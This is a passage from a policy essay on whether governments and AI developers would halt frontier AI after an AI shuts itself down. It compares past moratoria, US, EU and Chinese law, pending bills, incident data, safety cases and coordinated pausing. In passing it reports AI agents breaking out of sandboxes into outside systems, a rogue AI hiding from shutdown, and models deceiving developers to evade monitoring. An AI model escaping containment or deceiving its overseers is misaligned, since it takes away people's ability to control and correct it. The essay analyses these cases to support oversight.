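In one account, the players did stop. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington with AI experts and current or former officials, based on AI 2027, a fictional forecast of very fast AI progress. After an AI openly went rogue, the players took a few months to shut it down internationally and unplug all the servers. By then, a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the players lost.

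In five of these eight exercises, participants tried to shut down dangerous AI systems, but only the Washington account describes anything like a general halt, and that account is one player's recollection. These counts can't be used to estimate how often officials would choose to stop, partly because the organisers wrote the scenarios and, at RAND, also offered participants possible courses of action. A group may never discuss ending AI development if nobody asks about it. Participants also risk nothing by stopping in a game. The more useful finding is that even people who were willing to shut everything down found that they lacked the information, authority or time to do it.

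### Three moratoria that people kept for a while

Scientists and governments have given something up before to halt dangerous research. The three cases below differ in who could enforce the halt and in what the participants did during it.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Molecular biologists, at the request of eleven colleagues | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | The US government, as a funder |
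| What prompted it | A feared danger, with no accident | Fear of fallout, and the start of treaty talks | Accidents in government laboratories |
| What stopped | A few kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Nuclear test explosions | New federal money for making certain viruses more dangerous |
| How long it lasted | About seven months | Just under three years | Three years and two months |
| What continued | Other gene-splicing research | Weapons production, and tests by France | Exempted projects, and work paid for by others |
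| What ended it | Agreement on safety rules | The Soviet Union resumed testing | A new procedure for reviewing projects |

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Several of them had helped invent the technique. The group worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. They had no power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists respected it.

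In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

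This is the most encouraging case for anyone who wants to strengthen containment and start again. The biologists made their laboratories more secure, resumed work and caused no known disaster. But they also learned that the danger was smaller than they had thought, which justified relaxing the rules. Their task was also easier than AI developers' would be. Bacteria don't look for weaknesses in their containers, and the biologists were giving up only a few experiments for some months, in a field where there was not yet much money to be made.

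The moratorium on nuclear testing required enemies to show restraint, and an accident helped bring it about. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb turned out far more powerful than expected, and its fallout contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Public opposition to testing grew, but the three nuclear powers took more than four years to stop. The United States and Britain suspended their tests when treaty talks opened in Geneva on October 31, 1958. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the next few days and then stopped as well.

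No treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union to their moratorium on nuclear testing. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests over about two months, including the largest explosion people have ever made. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

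The Soviet test series must have taken months to prepare. A country could prepare for an atmospheric test in secret, even though the explosion itself was hard to hide, so the country that broke the moratorium got a head start. Fudenberg and Koh's model of secret sprints describes much the same problem among AI developers.

The moratorium also didn't stop the arms race. The American stockpile more than doubled during it. In 1963, the three countries signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept testing underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, and the moratorium may have helped bring it about. But the moratorium is a poor precedent for 1(d), because the danger people had objected to was fallout, and governments found a way to reduce it while continuing to improve their weapons.

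Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the worrying experiments make a virus deadlier or easier to catch. In summer 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency disclosed that one of its labs had contaminated a flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. That October, the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily.

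The government took those accidents as evidence that even good laboratories make mistakes. It halted gain-of-function experiments, where a mistake could be worst, even though none of the accidents came from one. It could instead have treated the accidents as lapses by a few laboratories, much as Meta and Google blamed the set-up of their tests in 2026.

The halt was narrow, however. It affected about 20 projects, around half of which officials later let go ahead, and it didn't cover scientists with private or foreign money. In December 2017, the government lifted the halt and introduced expert review of each project's risks and benefits. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

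All three halts lasted far longer than OpenAI's pauses of days or weeks in 2026, which shows that people can give up valuable work for months or years. None was permanent, and none covered a whole technology. In two, the people in charge resumed once they had rules they found acceptable, which is close to Conitzer's condition that people should be comfortable before continuing. In the third, one rival decided it had waited long enough.

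### Could accidents build support for a ban?

Accidents helped to bring about two of these halts. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider whether AI accidents could lead to a lasting ban. They list four ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years: scientists may be unable to build extremely powerful systems, people may ban them, the systems' goals may give them no reason to destroy us, or people may reliably detect and disable any that have such a reason. Such a ban would come closer to 1(d) than any of the past moratoria.

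They see serious obstacles to a ban. People don't agree that AI threatens their existence, developers and governments have a lot to gain from building it, and each of them expects the others to continue. An accident could convince people of the danger. It could also help rivals coordinate by giving them something obvious to prohibit, such as the ability that caused the accident.

A small accident is more likely to happen than a large one but less likely to change anyone's mind, and a very large one might leave nobody to impose a ban. For a ban to follow, it would have to be clear that an AI caused the accident and that developers couldn't have prevented it with a minor change. Near-accidents might be enough if people understood how close they had come to disaster.

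The three philosophers conclude that people who hope for a ban should be ready to use accidents when they happen. Their argument implies that safety work could backfire, because preventing small accidents may remove the warnings that would have led people to stop. Goldstein also co-wrote *Shutdown-seeking AI*, which argues that safe failures are useful because they let developers try again, whereas here a failure is useful because it might persuade developers to stop.

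The precedents the three philosophers offer are suggestive but weak. The Hindenburg disaster of 1937 ended the age of passenger airships, but aeroplanes were about to replace them anyway. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made it harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States. But rising costs had already led utilities to cancel many orders, and two new reactors in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024. The philosophers themselves point out that cars and air pollution kill millions of people a year, yet no one has banned the machines responsible, and that no accident has held back a technology for a thousand years.

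Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is ethical to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might turn out to be unnecessary. They also expect companies to describe a deadly malfunction as a "fixable technical glitch". A near-catastrophe would be harder to dismiss, but might come too late. They worry most that there may be no warning at all, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

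Sterri and Skjelbred propose relying on anger about lost jobs instead. If AI replaces workers quickly, unions and small businesses in many countries might demand a halt to frontier research, and mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch. They accept that this backlash could also come too late, and that unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power. Their plan also has an ethical problem, since it may involve supporting faster automation in the short run so that workers feel the harm.

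In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues answer part of the ethical objection by distinguishing between using an accident and causing one. They want people to prepare for the political moment after an accident. They don't propose causing accidents, or failing to prevent harm that one could be expected to prevent. This answer seems right but incomplete. A campaigner who drafts a law in advance does nothing wrong, but a researcher who gives up accident prevention because accidents are politically useful would be harder to defend.

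They also doubt the alternative, because they know of no case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry. Their best example of lasting success is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country also puts little pressure on another, so a European ban might have no effect on the United States or China. AI also becomes harder to give up as companies use it more widely.

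The nuclear and gain-of-function cases support the claim that accidents can prompt governments to act, even when the harm is limited or the accident involves a different kind of research. But both halts ended within about three years, so they don't support the hope for a permanent ban. The break-ins of 2026 fit the sceptics' prediction well, because several developers attributed them to faults in the test set-up and kept training. But there were plenty of warnings, so the break-ins don't show that there will be none. Sterri and Skjelbred have less evidence for their own proposal, which depends on a worldwide labour movement that hasn't yet formed.

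Neither paper discusses an AI that shuts itself down, which would be an unusual kind of near-accident. The ethical objection would not apply, because nobody would be hurt and the AI's designers would have hoped to learn of the danger this way. The shutdown would also address the worry about a missing alarm, as long as the design worked. But it would be a poor way to frighten the public, because there would be no victims or damage and the developer could truthfully say that a safety measure had worked as planned.

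## Would governments stop, or make developers stop?

Assumption 1(d) can fail because a government wants the stronger system for itself, or because it wants development to stop but can't make the companies obey. The United States had both problems in 2026, since its president opposed any slowdown and no American AI law gave anyone the power to halt a training run.

### What a state would give up

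A shutdown event may make an AI more attractive to a government. If an AI switches itself off by breaking out of a sandbox, its developers have shown that it can break into computers, and armies and spy agencies want that ability. The US government already works with such models. According to Perez, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies under a programme run with the government. The administration and Anthropic have also had a legal dispute over how the military may use the company's AI, according to Semafor.

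The economic motive is at least as strong. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump sees AI as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. If he halted development, investors would probably lose money the same day, and nobody could show that he had prevented a disaster. Prestige is also a motive. *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he describes the race with China as having a winner, a loser and no "second place".

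China has similar motives. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a 2025 plan called AI Plus aims to spread the technology through most of the economy. Its armed forces are preparing for what they call intelligentised warfare, in which AI helps to direct operations. But China's best models are some months behind the leading American ones, so a joint stop would keep China in second place while it lasted. That makes it harder to persuade officials in Beijing to accept a stop, even those who take the danger seriously.

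### Washington after the break-ins

The Trump administration began by removing rules that required safety reviews of frontier models, but by June 2026 it was restricting releases itself. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 after an export control barred all foreign nationals from the models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

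Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners at first, with the government approving each customer's access. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

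Three days later, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face. The government had worried about what customers might do with the model, but OpenAI was running it in an internal test with reduced safeguards. A review before release doesn't catch dangers that arise during internal testing.

The reviews also didn't follow clear rules. In August, five Democratic senators complained in a letter that the government's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Developers have little reason to prepare for a government halt if they can't tell what would trigger or end it.

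The summer's incidents didn't persuade Trump that development should slow. On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

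On September 29, Trump met AI executives at the White House, including Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before. It had also just disclosed that its agents had reached the websites of three federal agencies (The Straits Times, *AI bosses to attend meeting with Trump as safety pressure builds*).

That morning, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI. After lunch, he announced that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord, and he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord recommends four layers of checks on each company: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez finds nothing in it about halting an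 AI.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors. An auditor might find evidence that justifies a halt, but someone else would have to order the halt.

Congressional leaders were no more eager for a moratorium. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the day before the White House meeting that the country did not need one because "we'll lose the race to China".

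David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objected for a different reason. Axios reported in December that when Amodei set out his plan for federal legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture". He meant that the companies would control the rules meant to control them, and perhaps use those rules to keep out smaller competitors.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by convincing a federal judge in Washington that it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the draft expressly bars every other department or official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. After the June export order, it is easy to see why Anthropic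 wanted a judge involved, but such a bill would also make the company harder to stop. Sacks's objection is a good reason for Congress to write its own rules, but not for it to go without any, because a halt to frontier development would cost the biggest companies the most.

These events show that the administration will restrict access to a model when it sees a security threat, but has so far refused to restrict the development of stronger models. They don't directly test whether the United States would halt an AI project of its own, because private companies own the frontier models.

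### Would either country follow the other?

Chinese officials have sounded more open to restraint, at least when speaking abroad. In 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should drive fast without reliable brakes. This is closer to an argument for pacing than for a stop, since a driver with good brakes can go faster. Chinese developers released models in quick succession throughout the summer and early autumn of 2026, with no sign that Beijing tried to slow them.

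During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could help in a crisis, because a government whose power grid is under attack by runaway agents needs to know that no army sent them. The agreement doesn't commit either side to stop anything. A few days later, Trump said he hadn't wanted to cooperate further "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

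Roussel and colleagues' model of two states recommends the opposite, because the front-runner has the stronger reason to pause. Trump treats the lead as something to extend rather than as a chance to slow down safely. If he means what he says, he might become more willing to negotiate once China caught up, but by then both countries would have more dangerous systems.

Whether Johnson is right to fear losing to China also depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. American security agencies accuse several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. If so, an American stop would slow China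 as well, because Chinese developers would have no stronger American models to learn from. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called distillation only one factor among several, which would make this effect smaller.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered to stop if the other does. The closest they have come may be an agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It shows that the two countries can agree not to use AI for a particular purpose, but neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up almost nothing by agreeing.

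Biological weapons are an older case in which only one side stopped. The United States gave up its own in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because its military had little use for them. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. A great power will stop alone when it thinks it is giving up little, and neither the United States nor China thinks that about AI.

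American policy could change with public opinion. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Many of those voters may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills. A poll for the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown, but that president won't take office until January 2029.

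On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. That list doesn't include a duty to stop, although disclosure would help, since a state can't respond to a shutdown it doesn't know about. Trump has said that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026), so he may not sign even this.

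### What has stopped harmful AI so far

A government that wanted to stop a private company would still need the means and authority to do so. Perez's study of AI incidents is the most systematic evidence on what has been missing. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents, and he discarded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nobody stopped the AI in about 80% of the remaining 1,213 incidents, all but 241 of them.

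| What stopped the AI | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Automatic cutoffs, which containment plans rely on, were the least common. Public authorities and courts accounted for 99 of the stops, about 41%.

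Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, somebody already had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) was missing. Neither the models nor Perez found a case in which a stop would have been impossible.

Lawmakers could apparently fix most of the problem by giving somebody the power to order a stop, except with agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Among the 35 agentic systems that nobody had the means to stop, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. A law that lets an official order a stop would be of little use for most of these systems, because nobody could carry out the order.

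The agentic cases are also a poor guide to frontier models. Of the 30 with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots, and only six software agents. In the whole collection, Perez found just two systems that resisted being stopped. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept bringing up a political topic in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

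The counts depend on inexact classifications. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the AI, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and reclassified five. The large number of legal gaps also depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Someone who thought platforms lack the technology to screen out such content would get a different result.

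The data also end in May 2026, so they leave out that summer's break-ins. They also can't show what happened after a stop. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, a day after it began producing racist messages. That counts as a stop, although Microsoft released another chatbot later that year, and this later release matters more for 1(d) than Tay does.

### What the law allows in December 2026

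No federal AI law lets the US government halt development. In June, Trump signed an executive order asking officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The executive order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The June export order restricted who could use two finished models. It could have slowed Anthropic's research by denying foreign employees access to them, but it didn't forbid the company to train a stronger model.

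California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers some internal activity, since developers must report a model that deceives them to get round controls or monitoring. But they must do so only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified. New York has a similar law, and neither law gives the officials who receive reports any power to stop the AI.

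The European Union has gone further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, and the AI Act lets it require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's October revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion a year, roughly twice the estimated cost of a two-week pause but far less than the estimated cost of a year-long one.

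These powers concern the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training its successor in the United States. The Act also doesn't fully specify when a halted system may run again, so the Commission would have to decide.

The Act also may not cover the 2026 incidents. By October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. But the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue this exempts the companies' tests.

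The Commission has at least two possible answers. First, the Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that arise from development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Second, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol before the model took part in the break-in, so it is harder to describe it as still on its way to market. The second argument doesn't apply to the unreleased model that did most of the damage. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest during training and testing, when a shutdown event is most likely.

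China's rules let regulators suspend AI services, but Perez finds that they were written mainly to control information and don't address how to halt a model. This gap may matter less in China than elsewhere, because the government could very probably stop a private AI developer if it wanted to. In 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects and wrecked a large industry within weeks.

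### The bills before Congress

Three major proposals would give the US government more power over frontier AI, but none is law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover training as well as release. Developers would also have to report a loss of control, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) does not limit this to cases where someone is hurt. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* fairly described the July version as a transparency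 bill with an emergency power attached. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as the administration already does informally. Because the bill's main control comes at release, a company could learn a great deal from a stronger model, or use it to build the next one, before asking for approval. Schiff blames the industry's behaviour on the profit motive and a global collective action problem. The approval requirement would help with that problem only among companies that sell in the United States.

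The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, goes furthest. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them internally, not just before release. The government's AI testing centre could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research.

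A limit on growth would address one weakness of a containment plan, because smaller steps between models make it more likely that the next warning comes in time. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and OpenAI released two flagship models within about three months in autumn 2026. The emergency power to halt a model, though, would apply almost immediately.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and officials could check by inspecting its records and premises. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights. Investigators need them, but keeping them also leaves the model ready to restart.

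Representative Ted Lieu introduced this bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it probably wouldn't have applied to that incident because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The penalties may also be too small. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, which is less than OpenAI might lose from a year without new models. However, a company that openly defied the government would risk much more than the fine.

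| Law or proposal | Does it reach training and internal use? | Who could order a halt? | Who would probably decide on a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed before release; the power to withdraw a model covers the European market | European Commission | European Commission for sales in Europe; the company for everything else |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but only through reporting duties | Nobody | The company |
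| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Yes, in an emergency | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Mainly release | The new regulator | The new regulator, by approving the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, including limits on growth | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, once the model meets government standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, unless the company also offers the system to others | Homeland Security Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |

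Most of the emergency powers in these bills would be hard to use after a self-shutdown. FRONTIER requires an imminent catastrophic risk. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as one for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". But an AI that has switched itself off isn't an immediate danger to anyone. The danger comes from the stronger model that somebody may build next. Limits on growth or a ban could cover that model.

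Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for such a ban in September. It would permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy superintelligence, which they define to include any system that can match human cognitive performance. Of these proposals, only this one is permanent, as 1(d) requires. But it sets the limit at roughly human ability, so if a weaker system triggered a shutdown, companies could still build stronger ones up to that limit.

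Trump could veto any of these bills. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Most of the bills also give their emergency powers to a cabinet member, so an administration that dislikes the law would decide whether to use them.

### Could a court order a stop?

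Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for Congress. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

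A win in court would stop five rivals at once, so none of them would fall behind the others. It would not cover the Chinese developers, which could then catch up. Executives who see their warnings used against them in court may also say less about the next danger.

Judges tend to want proof of a specific danger before they let a government halt a whole industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. According to Perez, a court blocked the order partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. A government that stopped every AI developer because one company's model had escaped could face the same objection. In 2026 it would have had a good reply, because models from at least four developers had broken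 into outside systems.

Aviation regulators have shown that a state can impose a long halt and tie the restart to evidence. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and European regulators followed the next day. The United States, where Boeing is based, was the last of the main aviation authorities to act, on March 13. It relied on preliminary evidence and set no date for the aircraft's return. Regulators lifted the grounding in November 2020 but required specified repairs to each plane before it flew again. The grounding covered only one type of aircraft, and Boeing remained free to design new ones.

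## What could make a stop last?

Suppose a developer's best model has just shut itself down. Nobody was hurt. The developer's closest rival is three months behind. Its engineers can harden the sandbox in two weeks, but they need six months to find out where the danger begins. If the rival keeps going, a six-month stop would leave the developer three months behind, while a two-week stop would let it keep most of its lead.

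Judging by the events of 2026, this developer would restart within weeks. Researchers, company leaders and officials have proposed several ways to change its decision.

### Setting the conditions before the shutdown

The simplest proposal is for the developer to write down in advance what it must learn before it restarts. For example, it could promise to show how far the model is from being able to do serious harm, not just that the sandbox is stronger. Nobody else has to agree. If the developer publishes the condition, outsiders can compare it with what the developer does.

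But a company can rewrite its own conditions, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause alone. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the promise, argued that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals would work better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting the change openly. He still thinks it broke promises people had relied on, which makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

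Anthropic credits its old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. California and New York then put the idea into law. So a voluntary promise can spread to rivals even if the company that made it later gives it up.

In the example, the developer would probably keep to a written condition while it was still ahead. After about three months, its leaders would have to choose between keeping that promise and keeping their lead. They could protect the promise by deciding in advance that any weakening takes effect only after six months' notice. They could not then weaken it in response to this shutdown without openly breaking it.

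### Safety cases for training

A safety case turns such a condition into a full argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI now also writes one before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. He explained that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

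The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, developers should keep uneditable records of what agents did and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A serious alert should call the person on duty and pause the run automatically. OpenAI also wants staff to record their disagreements and imagine beforehand how a run might fail.

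Under these guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run. All three work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. Mowshowitz would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto as well. He also worries that a safety case built from a list of risks will miss any that nobody listed. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

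Even an imperfect safety case commits its writers to assumptions that an incident can disprove, as happened in September when an agent reached the internet. In the example, the assumption would be that the model can't get out of the inner sandbox. The shutdown disproves this, but after two weeks of hardening it would look true again, and the developer could restart with a safety case that appeared to hold.

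The safety case would prolong the stop only if it also had to show how much harm the next model could do if it escaped. Some of that evidence can come from smaller experiments, like those OpenAI ran in August before its largest training run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### Letting an outsider decide

An outsider who gains nothing from a restart would be harder to satisfy. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI developing ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Such an order would shift the burden of proof to the company. Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, made a similar point about OpenAI's training. He thought OpenAI assumed that reinforcement learning must go on and tried to minimise incidents, whereas the public expects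 a guarantee that training won't interfere with anyone else's systems.

Some outsiders already work inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working among their staff. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, which signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16.

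Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitors would detect a model planning to do so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns only from talking to employees, though it can report that OpenAI refused to give it.

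In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. Under the arrangement, Apollo assesses and reports, while OpenAI decides whether to train.

If an outsider had the final decision, the developer in the example probably couldn't restart after two weeks. An outsider who gains nothing from AI progress may have no reason ever to approve a restart, though published criteria and a right of appeal would help. The more serious problem is that the outsider would hold back one company while its rival caught up. The developer has little reason to hand over this power unless the rival does the same.

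### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to bind both companies. Under their proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They then study the capability, add safeguards and resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

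Alaga and Schuett describe four ways a pause could work. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and pause whenever any of their models failed the auditor's tests, or the law could require them to test and pause.

A self-shutdown would make a good trigger for such a scheme because it is harder to dispute than a test score. In the example, both companies would stop for six months and the developer would still be three months ahead at the end, so it would have little reason to restart early if it could check that its rival had also stopped. A shared auditor could do the checking. METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might be able to confirm to each that the other had stopped, if both allowed it.

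The rival has less reason to like this arrangement. It would be giving up a chance to take the lead because of a model it had never seen. It might suspect that the other company's AI had merely found a code in a file, so the auditor would have to tell it enough about the shutdown to show that the danger was real.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Alaga and Schuett considered this a main problem with their scheme. Amodei also thinks that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support. Altman said in September that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law to begin giving the public confidence in their safety. Companies can use safety cases and auditors without either, but it is much less clear that they could jointly halt. They wouldn't need an agreement if a law required the halt.

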